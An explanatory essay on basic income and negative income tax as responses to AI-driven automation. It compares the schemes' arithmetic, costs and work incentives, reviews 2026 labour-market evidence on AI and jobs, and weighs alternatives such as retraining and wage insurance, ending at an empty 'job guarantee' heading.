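# Basic income and negative income tax as responses to automation: the arguments, the experiments and the political record

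## Basic income and negative income tax: what they are and how they differ

A guaranteed income is cash that the state pays so that nobody's income falls below a set floor, whether or not they work. There are two main ways to pay it. A basic income (also called universal basic income, or UBI) goes to every individual at regular intervals, rich or poor. A negative income tax (NIT) goes only to people below a certain income and shrinks as they earn more. Economists have proposed such schemes since the 1940s, mostly as remedies for poverty and badly designed welfare. In the 2010s, people also began to argue for them as a response to displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software. Hoynes and Rothstein (2018), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, counted 30 appearances of "universal basic income" in the New York Times in 2017 and none before 2014.

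Basic income and negative income tax are arithmetically almost the same, though people often treat them as rivals. A good part of the public argument about their cost comes from overlooking this similarity.

### What counts as a guaranteed income

*About basic income*, from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association devoted to the idea, defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment made to every individual rather than to households, with no means test and no requirement to work or look for work. The definition sets no minimum amount, so $50 a month to everyone would qualify. Hoynes and Rothstein use a stricter definition, which requires a payment large enough to live on without earnings. By that standard, they found that no rich country had ever run a basic income, even as an experiment. Some writers call a payment large enough to live on a "full" basic income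 and anything less a "partial" one.

A negative income tax needs two numbers. The guarantee, G, is the amount someone with no other income receives. The taper rate, t, is the share of each extra dollar of earnings that a person loses, through a smaller payment or a higher tax.

Writers and governments use these terms inconsistently. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses "guaranteed income" only for unconditional cash that goes to selected residents, but the term can also include basic income. In 2017 the Canadian province of Ontario launched what it called a basic income pilot, a temporary trial of payments to a limited group. It offered a single person up to $16,989 a year, less 50% of any earnings, which is a negative income tax. A writer on the LSE blog objected that such payments are neither individual nor unconditional.

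Ordinary means-tested welfare also puts a floor under incomes, and a negative income tax is means-tested in a sense, since the payment depends on income. They differ in who can claim and how fast the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, went mostly to single mothers. In the median state, by Hoynes and Rothstein's figures, it guaranteed a family of three about $600 a month in 2017 dollars. For most of its history it withdrew a dollar of benefit for each dollar earned above a small allowance, so support ended once earnings reached about $8,600 a year. Tobin, Pechman and Mieszkowski (1967), in *Is a Negative Income Tax Practical?*, described this as in effect a 100 per cent tax on the recipient's earnings. In most places, a father in a two-parent family could claim nothing, even if he could not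 find a job that paid enough to support them. The programme that replaced AFDC moved further from a guaranteed income by adding strict work requirements and lifetime limits.

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job, for a limited time and normally on condition that they look for another. Someone who has never found work generally gets nothing. Tobin and colleagues regarded it as deferred pay for earlier work, and would have counted it as income when calculating a family's negative tax.

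Wage subsidies have no guarantee. The best known is the US Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). In 2017 the credit for a parent of two started at zero, grew by 40 cents with each dollar earned to a maximum of a little over $5,500, stayed level until earnings came close to $20,000, and then shrank by about 21 cents on the dollar. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, calls it a type of negative income tax, and it does look like one over the range where it shrinks. But because G is zero, the EITC gives nothing to people who have no work all year, who are the people the automation argument is about.

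### Where the idea came from

Juliet Rhys-Williams, a British writer and politician, proposed a negative income tax in the early 1940s, around the time of the Beveridge Report, the plan for Britain's postwar welfare state. Zamora Vargas's *Welfare without the Welfare State* (2022) dates the American economist Milton Friedman's work on his own version to the same years, though Friedman took two decades to bring it to a wide public.

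Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, started from the existing income tax, which exempted the first $600 of a person's income. He proposed paying people with incomes below the exemption a percentage of the shortfall, just as people above it paid tax on the excess. At a 50% rate, someone $100 below the exemption would receive $50, and someone with no income would receive $300. He wanted these payments to replace the "rag bag" of existing measures, including farm price supports and public housing. He estimated that those measures cost $33 billion in 1961, enough to give nearly $6,000 to every household in the poorest tenth.

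Robert Lampman of the University of Wisconsin also has a claim to the idea of a negative income tax. According to Econlib, the tax economist Joseph Pechman credited him with at least simultaneous discovery and with bringing it to government planners in 1965. James Tobin of Yale, with Pechman and Peter Mieszkowski, then worked through the practical problems of running such a tax. Friedman hoped it would hold welfare spending down or cut it. But Moffitt points out that many of the liberals who took up his proposal liked it because a national income floor that covered everyone would push spending up.

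### The formula, and why the two schemes match

The whole of a simple negative income tax fits in one line:

net payment = G − tY

Here Y is the person's income from all other sources. If G is $12,000 a year and t is 40%, someone with no other income receives $12,000. For someone who earns $10,000, the payment falls by $4,000 to $8,000, for a total income of $18,000. The payment reaches zero at the break-even income, which is G divided by t, or $12,000 ÷ 0.40 = $30,000. Above that, the payment is negative, which means the person pays tax. Someone who earns $60,000 pays $12,000 and keeps $48,000.

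Replacing the negative income tax with a $12,000 payment to everybody and a flat 40% tax on all earnings would leave everyone's net income unchanged. A person earning $10,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $4,000 in tax, a net gain of $8,000. A person earning $60,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $24,000 in tax, a net loss of $12,000. Under either scheme, a person ends the year with G + (1 − t)Y, where G is the guaranteed amount, t is the tax rate and Y is earnings.

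| Earnings | Basic income | Tax at 40% | Net payment, either scheme | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 | $18,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 | $48,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | −$28,000 | $72,000 |
| Total: $200,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | −$20,000 | $180,000 |

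If these five people were the entire country, the basic income would have a gross cost of $60,000, the total the state pays out. The net cost, the money that moves from net payers to net recipients, would be $20,000, made up of $12,000 for the person with no income and $8,000 for the person on $10,000. The remaining $40,000 would return to the state in tax from the same people who received it. Under the negative income tax, the state would pay out $20,000 and collect $40,000, compared with $60,000 and $80,000 under the basic income. Either way, it would have $20,000 left for other spending.

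Any basic income and tax schedule, flat or not, can be matched by a negative income tax that gives the same net payment at every level of earnings. Comparing a negative income tax that has a 40% taper with a basic income that has no new tax is misleading. It sets a net cost against a gross one, which makes the basic income seem to cost several times as much. Hoynes and Rothstein's estimate that $12,000 for every American adult would cost about $3 trillion a year is a gross figure.

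### Where the equivalence fails in practice

If the tax office paid a negative income tax only after the annual return, somebody who lost a job in February might wait more than a year for help. Tobin and colleagues therefore wanted payments every week or twice a month, and saw two workable methods. In the first, families who expected a low income would send in a declaration, something like a postcard, and receive their estimated net benefit in instalments. Some would underestimate their income and have to repay money. In the second, the government would mail the full allowance to every family and employers would withhold the offsetting tax from wages. A couple would get 24 cheques of $66.67 a year and lose half of their earnings up to about $322 a month. Families who expected no net gain could opt out of both the cheques and the extra withholding. For those who stayed in, the second method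 would effectively be a basic income. Lampman (1969), in *Negative Income Taxation*, described a similar arrangement, with $125 a month for every family of four.

The timing of income also affects how much a family gains when its earnings vary from year to year. Under the more generous of Tobin and colleagues' plans, which guaranteed a family of four $2,600 a year with a 50% taper, a family that earned $10,000 spread evenly over three years would receive $2,800 in total. A family that earned the same $10,000 in one year and nothing in the other two would gain $4,086 overall, because in its good year it would pay ordinary income tax at rates far below 50%. A single flat rate on all income would remove this difference.

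A difference that is harder to resolve is whether payments are based on individuals or households. BIEN's definition of basic income requires payment to individuals. Designers of negative income taxes have usually assessed the family, because two people live more cheaply together than apart, and because few taxpayers want to support the penniless spouse of a rich man. Assessing the family penalizes couples for living together. Ontario's pilot offered a couple up to $24,027, while two single people could get up to $33,978 between them, so moving in together cost up to $9,951 a year. Tobin and colleagues tried to reduce this penalty by giving the first two adults in a family equal allowances. The problem has no complete solution. Moffitt cites the standard result that a tax system cannot be progressive, assess families by their joint income, and be neutral about marriage all at the same time.

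Take-up, the share of eligible people who actually receive a benefit, may also differ. An automatic payment reaches people who would never fill in a form. Only about half of those eligible for AFDC took it up, and researchers cite stigma as one reason. But at least 80% of those eligible for the EITC take it up, even though it is neither universal nor automatic, so a means test need not put people off. Hoynes and Rothstein conclude that nobody yet knows how much universality by itself reduces stigma. The effect of paperwork is easier to judge. Tobin and colleagues observed that requiring declarations puts the burden of acting on people who need the money, while automatic payment shifts it to people who don't, who are more likely to manage the forms.

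Finally, the two schemes look very different in a government budget. In the example, a finance minister who proposes the basic income has to defend $60,000 of spending and $80,000 of tax, compared with $20,000 and $40,000 for the negative income tax. The negative income tax may not be easier to defend politically, though, because a cheque for everyone lets even well-off taxpayers feel that they get something. Hoynes and Rothstein take this advantage of the basic income seriously, although it makes no difference to the accounts. Friedman counted it as a merit of the negative income tax that it made the cost to society explicit, but he also worried that this feature might lead a majority to vote itself payments at the expense of an unwilling minority. He saw no remedy except the electorate's self-restraint.

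### What it does to the incentive to work

Economists distinguish two reasons why a guaranteed income might lead people to work less. The income effect is working less because one has more money. The substitution effect is working less because an extra hour pays less. With a 40% taper, for example, an extra hour at $15 brings in $9. For someone below the break-even income who previously had neither a payment nor a tax, both effects are reasons to work less. For someone well above it, the effects conflict, because that person is poorer than before, which is a reason to work more, but keeps less of each extra dollar, which is a reason to work less.

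Once the tax that pays for a basic income is counted, the person on $10,000 keeps 60 cents of an extra dollar under either a basic income or a negative income tax. Supporters of basic income sometimes leave out this tax when they argue that the scheme doesn't affect the incentive to work, because nobody loses the payment by taking a job. The payment alone has only an income effect, and perhaps a small one. Hoynes and Rothstein applied typical estimates of how people respond to extra money and found that a $12,000 payment would reduce hours worked by between 1.6% and 3.3%.

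The effect of a taper also depends on what it replaces. For someone out of work, a 40% taper is a large improvement on welfare with a 100% taper, which was Friedman's main selling point. But Moffitt shows why a lower taper need not raise the total amount of work. It raises the break-even income, so the scheme reaches people who previously earned too much to qualify, and some of them will cut their hours. In simulations he reports for single mothers with a guarantee of half the poverty line, lowering the taper from 100% to 75% shrinks the loss of work from 0.81 to 0.49 hours a week if people respond weakly to incentives, but increases it from 2.06 to 2.22 hours if they respond strongly.

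Whether a fall in working hours counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the guaranteed income. Supporters who want it to free people from welfare traps hope it will lead to more work, but those who expect machines to take the jobs may regard shorter hours as harmless, or even as the goal.

### Guarantee, taper and cost

The break-even formula means that a scheme cannot combine a high guarantee, a low taper and a low cost. Suppose the five people in the example keep the $12,000 guarantee, but the taper is cut to 20% so that work pays better. The break-even income doubles to $60,000. The person on $30,000 now receives $6,000 net, the person on $60,000 breaks even, and only the person on $100,000 contributes, with $8,000. Net payments total $28,000, so the scheme is $20,000 short. At a 20% rate, it balances only if the guarantee drops to $8,000.

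In general, if a flat tax funds only the basic income, its rate must equal G divided by average income. In the example, that is $12,000 ÷ $40,000, or 30%. This rate doesn't cover any other spending, such as schools or pensions, and it assumes that nobody earns less because of the scheme.

Lampman faced the same problem with real numbers. In the late 1960s a family of four paid no income tax on its first $3,000, roughly the poverty line. If the government guaranteed the family that full amount and also stopped payments once it earned $3,000, the taper would have to be 100%. With a 50% taper, payments would continue up to $6,000, well above the poverty line. "The harsh nature of choices begins to appear," Lampman wrote. He gave up the high guarantee, and his own plan paid a family of four at most $750 a year, at a cost of about $4 billion. He admitted that it would lift no family out of poverty.

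Tobin and colleagues estimated that their generous schedule would cost $26 billion a year with a 50% taper and $49.3 billion with a taper of one third, before savings on other programmes. They thought the country could afford a generous plan, but recommended starting with the meagre schedule, which guaranteed a family of four $1,600 with a 40% taper. They hoped that states with a high cost of living would add to it. In 1980 Milton and Rose Friedman also chose a low guarantee, below the combined payments from existing programmes. They acknowledged that this would be politically difficult because some poor families would end up worse off.

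### Four meanings of "mainstream"

Predictions that guaranteed income will become mainstream are hard to check because "mainstream" can mean at least four things. It can mean that governments discuss the idea, commission studies of it or pay for pilots. It can mean that most voters support it in polls or referendums, though a poll that doesn't mention the tax needed to fund it is weak evidence. In a more demanding sense, it means that a major party adopts the policy or that legislators put it in a bill with a real prospect of passing. In the most demanding sense, it means that the policy becomes law and the payments survive a change of government and a bad year for the budget.

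By the early 1970s, the US government was paying for large experiments with the negative income tax, and President Nixon had sent Congress a version of it. But Moffitt notes that the policy has never passed in its pure form.

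## The argument that automation will make wages an unreliable source of income

Most households of working age live mainly on wages. According to the automation argument for a guaranteed income, wages will stop supporting a large share of them, and no existing benefit will make up the difference. The argument has five steps:

1. Machines and software will do a large and growing share of the tasks that people now do for pay.
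2. New tasks for people will not appear fast enough to replace the lost ones.
3. Wages will therefore stop supporting many households.
4. Existing benefits assume short spells between jobs, so they will not fill the gap.
5. Income must therefore reach people separately from work.

One can accept the argument's first step and reject the rest. Forecasters in the 1960s expected machines to end mass employment, but new kinds of work appeared, so the claim about new tasks needs a better defence than it had then.

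### How automation affects jobs and wages

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so the same output takes less human work (the displacement effect). It also makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on other things, and both create work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines.

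Suppose 100 translators each work 40 hours a week and together translate 1,000 documents a week, spending four hours on each. Software then writes the first draft, which cuts a translator's time to two hours per document. If orders stayed the same, 50 translators would lose their jobs. But each machine draft also takes half an hour to check, which brings the total to 2.5 hours, and lower prices lead customers to order more translations. The effect on employment depends on how much orders grow.

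| | Before | Orders rise 20% | Orders rise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents a week | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Hours per document | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total hours | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Translators | 100 | 75 | 100 |

The 25 translators who lose their jobs when orders rise by only 20% may find work elsewhere, because customers who pay less for translation have more to spend on other things. But as the software improves, it takes far more orders to keep every translator employed. If a document took only six minutes of a person's time, orders would have to rise fortyfold.

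Wages can fall even if employment doesn't. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. If output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, wages total 60. If automation cuts the share to 50%, output has to rise above 120 before workers as a group are better off. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude that a machine that raises output only slightly can be worse for workers than one that raises it a lot, even if both take over the same tasks.

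The historical record gives some support to both sides. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced demand for American labour by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks increased it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But those jobs emerged over 78 years, during which only people could do most of the new work.

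The best reason to expect a different outcome from AI is that a sufficiently general system could learn new tasks about as soon as they appeared. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can keep rising forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates work for them.

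### Three outcomes that call for different policies

People who argue about automation and guaranteed income often have different futures in mind.

If the disruption is temporary, people who lose their jobs find others at similar pay within a few months or years, and they need money only until then. A guaranteed income would help them, but so would longer unemployment benefits, at a much lower cost.

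A second possibility is a lasting fall in wages for some groups. An insurance clerk whose job disappears may find work in a warehouse at half the salary and never earn more. Unemployment insurance does nothing for someone who has a job, but a negative income tax would make up part of the loss. Under the earlier example, with a $12,000 guarantee and a 40% taper, a clerk earning $50,000 pays $8,000 and keeps $42,000. On $25,000, the same person receives $2,000 and has $27,000. Pay has fallen by $25,000 but income by only $15,000. A wage subsidy could do something similar without a guaranteed income.

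Under near-full automation, machines do almost everything more cheaply than people, so nobody can charge much more for an hour's work than a machine would cost to do it. Most households then lose their wages permanently. Neither insurance nor wage subsidies help, because people have no job to return to and no wage to top up. This is the only outcome in which the whole five-step argument clearly holds. Near-full automation would also undermine the simplest way to pay for a guaranteed income, a flat tax on earnings, because few earnings would be left to tax.

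### How much paid work AI can already do

There is strong evidence that machines can take over a large share of the tasks people do at a computer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, which are largely software work. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

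Tasks that call for judgement are not obviously safer from automation. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. People who expected to move from doing research to directing it may not keep that new task for long.

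Being able to complete tasks is still far from being able to replace workers. A model that succeeds half the time saves labour only if checking its work takes little time. A computer can check the answers to METR's longest tasks, but not most of what a manager or a teacher does. Nurses, cooks and electricians work with their hands, and progress on software is weak evidence about how soon machines will do their jobs. Firms also need time to reorganise around a new tool, so employment figures for 2026 can reflect how businesses have used AI so far but can't measure what it is able to do.

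### Jobs and pay in late 2026

The American economy shows no sign yet of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. But Rainey (2026) pointed out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. The economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen 3% over the year, while prices had risen 3.7%. Among the economists Rainey quoted, Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was so close to full employment that few people were left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thought it was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" state.

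Most of the research on AI also points to slow hiring. The best-known evidence comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll records of millions of American workers to compare occupations that AI could affect a great deal with those it could affect less. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more,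 and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Unemployment has also risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) traces this to people taking longer to find work, not to faster job losses. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) studied 34.8 million job postings by public companies. It measured how closely each company's share price moved with the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A link one standard deviation stronger predicted 3.2% lower growth in job postings over nine months, with the fall concentrated in non-senior jobs. The measure is indirect because it relies on investors' judgments about which firms AI will affect, but it separates agents from AI in general, which had no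 significant link to postings once Tsyvinski accounted for agents.

Estimates that include jobs never created are larger but less certain. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in November 2026 than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply, according to a report by two research groups described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named two possible causes besides automation: higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that the earlier growth trend would have continued.

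Young workers often suffer first when hiring slows, whatever the reason, which is the main difficulty with blaming AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's list of exposed industries to earlier recessions. In government records up to the end of 2025, young workers' employment in those industries had fallen about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. The same measure fell by between 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes but not this time, which fits the AI explanation better. In a separate household survey, however, Meng and Chen found a 12% relative decline that shrank to about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance, when they weighted the data differently.

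The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But they also report that it shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use.

Some studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment. If AI were closing off entry-level work, unemployment among 2026 graduates should have been unusually high that summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that it did not jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according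 to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings don't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. That graduate would probably earn less, however, so pay matters as much as employment.

The evidence on pay is thin. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the asset manager Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study found almost the reverse, with a change in employment but hardly any in base pay. In the Apollo study, the largest fall, 24.3%, was among service workers, although most observers expect AI to affect other workers first. Some of the measured effect may come from pay at the bottom of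 the market, which rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then slowed.

AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, though nobody has established how much of the decline it caused. This is consistent with a temporary disruption or a lasting loss for one group, but is far from near-full automation. However, the payroll data end in June 2026, and if the rate METR measured has held, the time horizon of the best models has more than doubled since then.

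### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI and jobs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that US employers announce. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026), employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 40% of that month's total and more than for any other reason. The monthly number swings widely, from about 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393 from January to November, or 21% of all announced cuts.

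This is a small number in an economy where employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in a typical month. The November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) also shows that announced job cuts for all reasons were down 41% from the first eleven months of 2025. Much of that drop reflects the large federal job cuts of early 2025.

An employer's stated reason for cutting jobs may not be the real one. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. One that is cutting staff to pay for data centres can also cite AI, even if no software does the old work. Announcements can describe plans that are years away. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some employers will keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

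The counts show that more managers are willing to connect AI with job cuts, but they can't measure how many workers machines replaced. They also leave out jobs that employers never advertised, where the other research suggests most of the effect has been.

### When unemployment benefits run out

The claim that existing benefits are designed for short spells out of work is largely true of the United States. Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, and some for much less. Under the rules in force in 2025, a worker in Florida could receive at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total, while the maximum total in Massachusetts was more than $26,000. In late 2025, about a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or longer, which is past the limit in almost every state.

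Many unemployed people don't qualify for unemployment insurance. Claimants need a recent record of earnings and must have lost their job through no fault of their own, which excludes first-time jobseekers, most people who quit and most of the self-employed. In recent years only about three in ten unemployed Americans have drawn regular benefits, partly because some who are eligible never claim them. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring young people, many of those harmed will get no unemployment insurance because they had no job to lose.

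A federal programme adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate gets high enough. It would respond poorly to job losses from automation, because people who stop looking for work lower the unemployment rate, so the extra weeks might never start.

After the benefits end, a single adult without children has little other support. Federal cash welfare goes to families with children. Most able-bodied adults without dependants can get food stamps for only three months in any three years, unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week.

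Workers who lose long-held jobs tend to earn less for years, even after they find new ones. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), studied men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. If automation put many people out of work at once, the larger figure would be the better guide.

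*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, reports strong evidence that losing a job involuntarily damages mental health and life satisfaction by more than the fall in income would explain. The damage grows the longer a person is out of work, but strong safety nets reduce it. Retired people are generally content as long as they chose to stop working.

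Governments can close these gaps, and have closed some of them before. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended unemployment benefits to as many as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states, and in 2020 it temporarily covered the self-employed. Germany pays most workers under 50 unemployment insurance for a year and then a means-tested benefit with no fixed end date, although it expects recipients to look for work. Another country could copy that system without adopting a guaranteed income, and it would probably be enough for a temporary disruption.

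Even if automation makes wages unreliable, it doesn't necessarily follow that governments should provide an income without work. They could instead create jobs, subsidise low pay or give people part-ownership of the machines. With a guaranteed income, nobody has to prove why they lost work, which is useful because even economists with millions of payroll records can't tell whether AI was the cause. But the guarantee is a minimum income, not a replacement for a salary. A guarantee of $12,000 would cover only a fifth of the income lost by someone who earned $60,000.

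### Whether spending would collapse without wages

Another argument for a guaranteed income is that automation could leave businesses without enough customers. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made it in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and again in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Each firm saves money by automating, but if they all do it, they eliminate the wages that people spend on their products. Rich owners can't make up the difference, because someone with a thousand times the income doesn't buy a thousand times as many cars. Ford concluded that the economy could spiral downwards unless people had some other income, and he proposed a guaranteed one.

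Economists usually reply that income doesn't vanish when wages fall. Any sales revenue that doesn't go to workers or suppliers goes to the government or the firm's owners. The owners may spend it on different things, such as yachts or new factories, and production will shift to match. If total spending falls short, a central bank can cut interest rates and a government can spend more or tax less. On this view, automation may make the distribution of income terrible, but it doesn't have to cause a slump.

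The disagreement is about what happens to the money that owners don't spend on themselves. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If workers spend 95% of their income and owners 50%, consumption is 57 + 20 = 77, and the remaining 23 has to be sold as investment goods, to the government or abroad. Now suppose automation cuts wages to 30 and raises owners' income to 70. Consumption falls to 28.5 + 35 = 63.5, leaving 36.5 to be sold in those other ways. If firms want to spend the extra 13.5 on machines and data centres, there is no slump. If they see no customers for what the new machines would make, Ford is right, at least until the government acts. Taxing owners 30 and paying it to workers would bring consumption back to 77.

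Lower interest rates may not be enough to close a gap of this size, since they can't fall much below zero. Simulations often can't settle the question, because the economist has to decide in advance what happens to unspent income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a version of the task model in which capital's share of income rises with automation, and assumes that the economy always runs at full capacity and that investment absorbs whatever people don't consume. These assumptions rule out Ford's collapse, but ownership remains a problem. In the model, a country that imports its AI sends about an eighth of its output abroad in licence fees, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital.

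The US economy in late 2026 does not look like the one Ford describes. Prices are rising by 3.7% a year, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers struggling with high interest rates. A collapse in demand would normally lower both inflation and interest rates. Heavy investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. That investment could replace the demand lost with workers' wages for some years, but only while investors expect someone to buy what the machines produce.

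## Cash compared with jobs, retraining and ownership shares

If automation does cause lasting losses, whether unconditional cash is the right response depends on what people have lost. An insurance clerk whose skills have lost their value needs new skills or a supplement to lower pay. If employers no longer need most people, those people lose their income, their daily occupation and the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and cash directly replaces only the income.

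Each of the main alternatives to a guaranteed income suits some kinds of automation better than others. The least familiar, universal basic capital, gives everyone a share in companies or in a common investment fund.

| Policy | Temporary disruption | Lasting pay cuts for some groups | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Helps, but also pays people who lost nothing | Makes up part of the loss | Works if the state can tax the machines' owners |
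| Retraining | Helps if the new occupation lasts | Can restore some of the lost pay | Leaves nothing to train for |
| Wage insurance | Speeds up the return to work | Helps for as long as it pays | Has no wage to top up |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Suits the problem well | Stop once someone takes a worse job | Run out, unless they have no time limit |
| Job guarantee | Helps, but takes time to set up | Sets a floor under pay | Provides an income and an occupation, perhaps in work nobody needs |
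| Shorter hours | Can prevent layoffs | Spread the loss | Leave little work to share |
| Ownership shares | Build up too slowly | Help if the shares are large | Pay more as owners' income grows |

### Retraining, insurance and shorter hours

Much of the American evidence on retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered training and extended benefits until Congress let it lapse in 2022. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet, in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), compared participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less than the comparison group. D'Amico and Schochet estimated the net loss to society at about $54,000 per participant.

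But people who sign up for two years of training may already have had worse prospects. Ben Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). The government assigned applications to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others, so chance partly decided who got help. Workers who got it gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total. The annual gain had shrunk to zero by the end of the decade.

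Hyman's method is more convincing, so retraining can work. But a worker leaving a furniture factory could train for a job that imports didn't threaten, whereas workers displaced by AI have to guess what machines will still be unable to do when a two-year course ends.

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half of their lost wages for up to two years, with a cap of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, enough for the scheme to pay for itself. The clerk whose salary falls from $50,000 to $25,000 would get $12,500 a year from wage insurance without a cap, while a guaranteed income with a 40% taper would replace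 $10,000. But wage insurance usually ends after a year or two, and it pays nothing to someone who can't find work.

Longer unemployment benefits do cover people without work. In Germany they delayed the return to work only slightly, despite the usual worry that recipients will stop looking for jobs. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender, in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (2012), found that an extra month of benefits kept people out of work for about three more days. The greater weakness of these benefits is that they miss people who take worse-paid jobs and graduates who have never worked.

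Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. If machines take over a fifth of the work at a firm with 100 employees, cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 would keep all 100 employed. Their weekly pay would fall by a fifth unless hourly pay rose by 25%, which would give the firm another reason to automate. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting with large firms. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found in *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008) that total employment did not change but more people took second jobs.

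### A job guarantee

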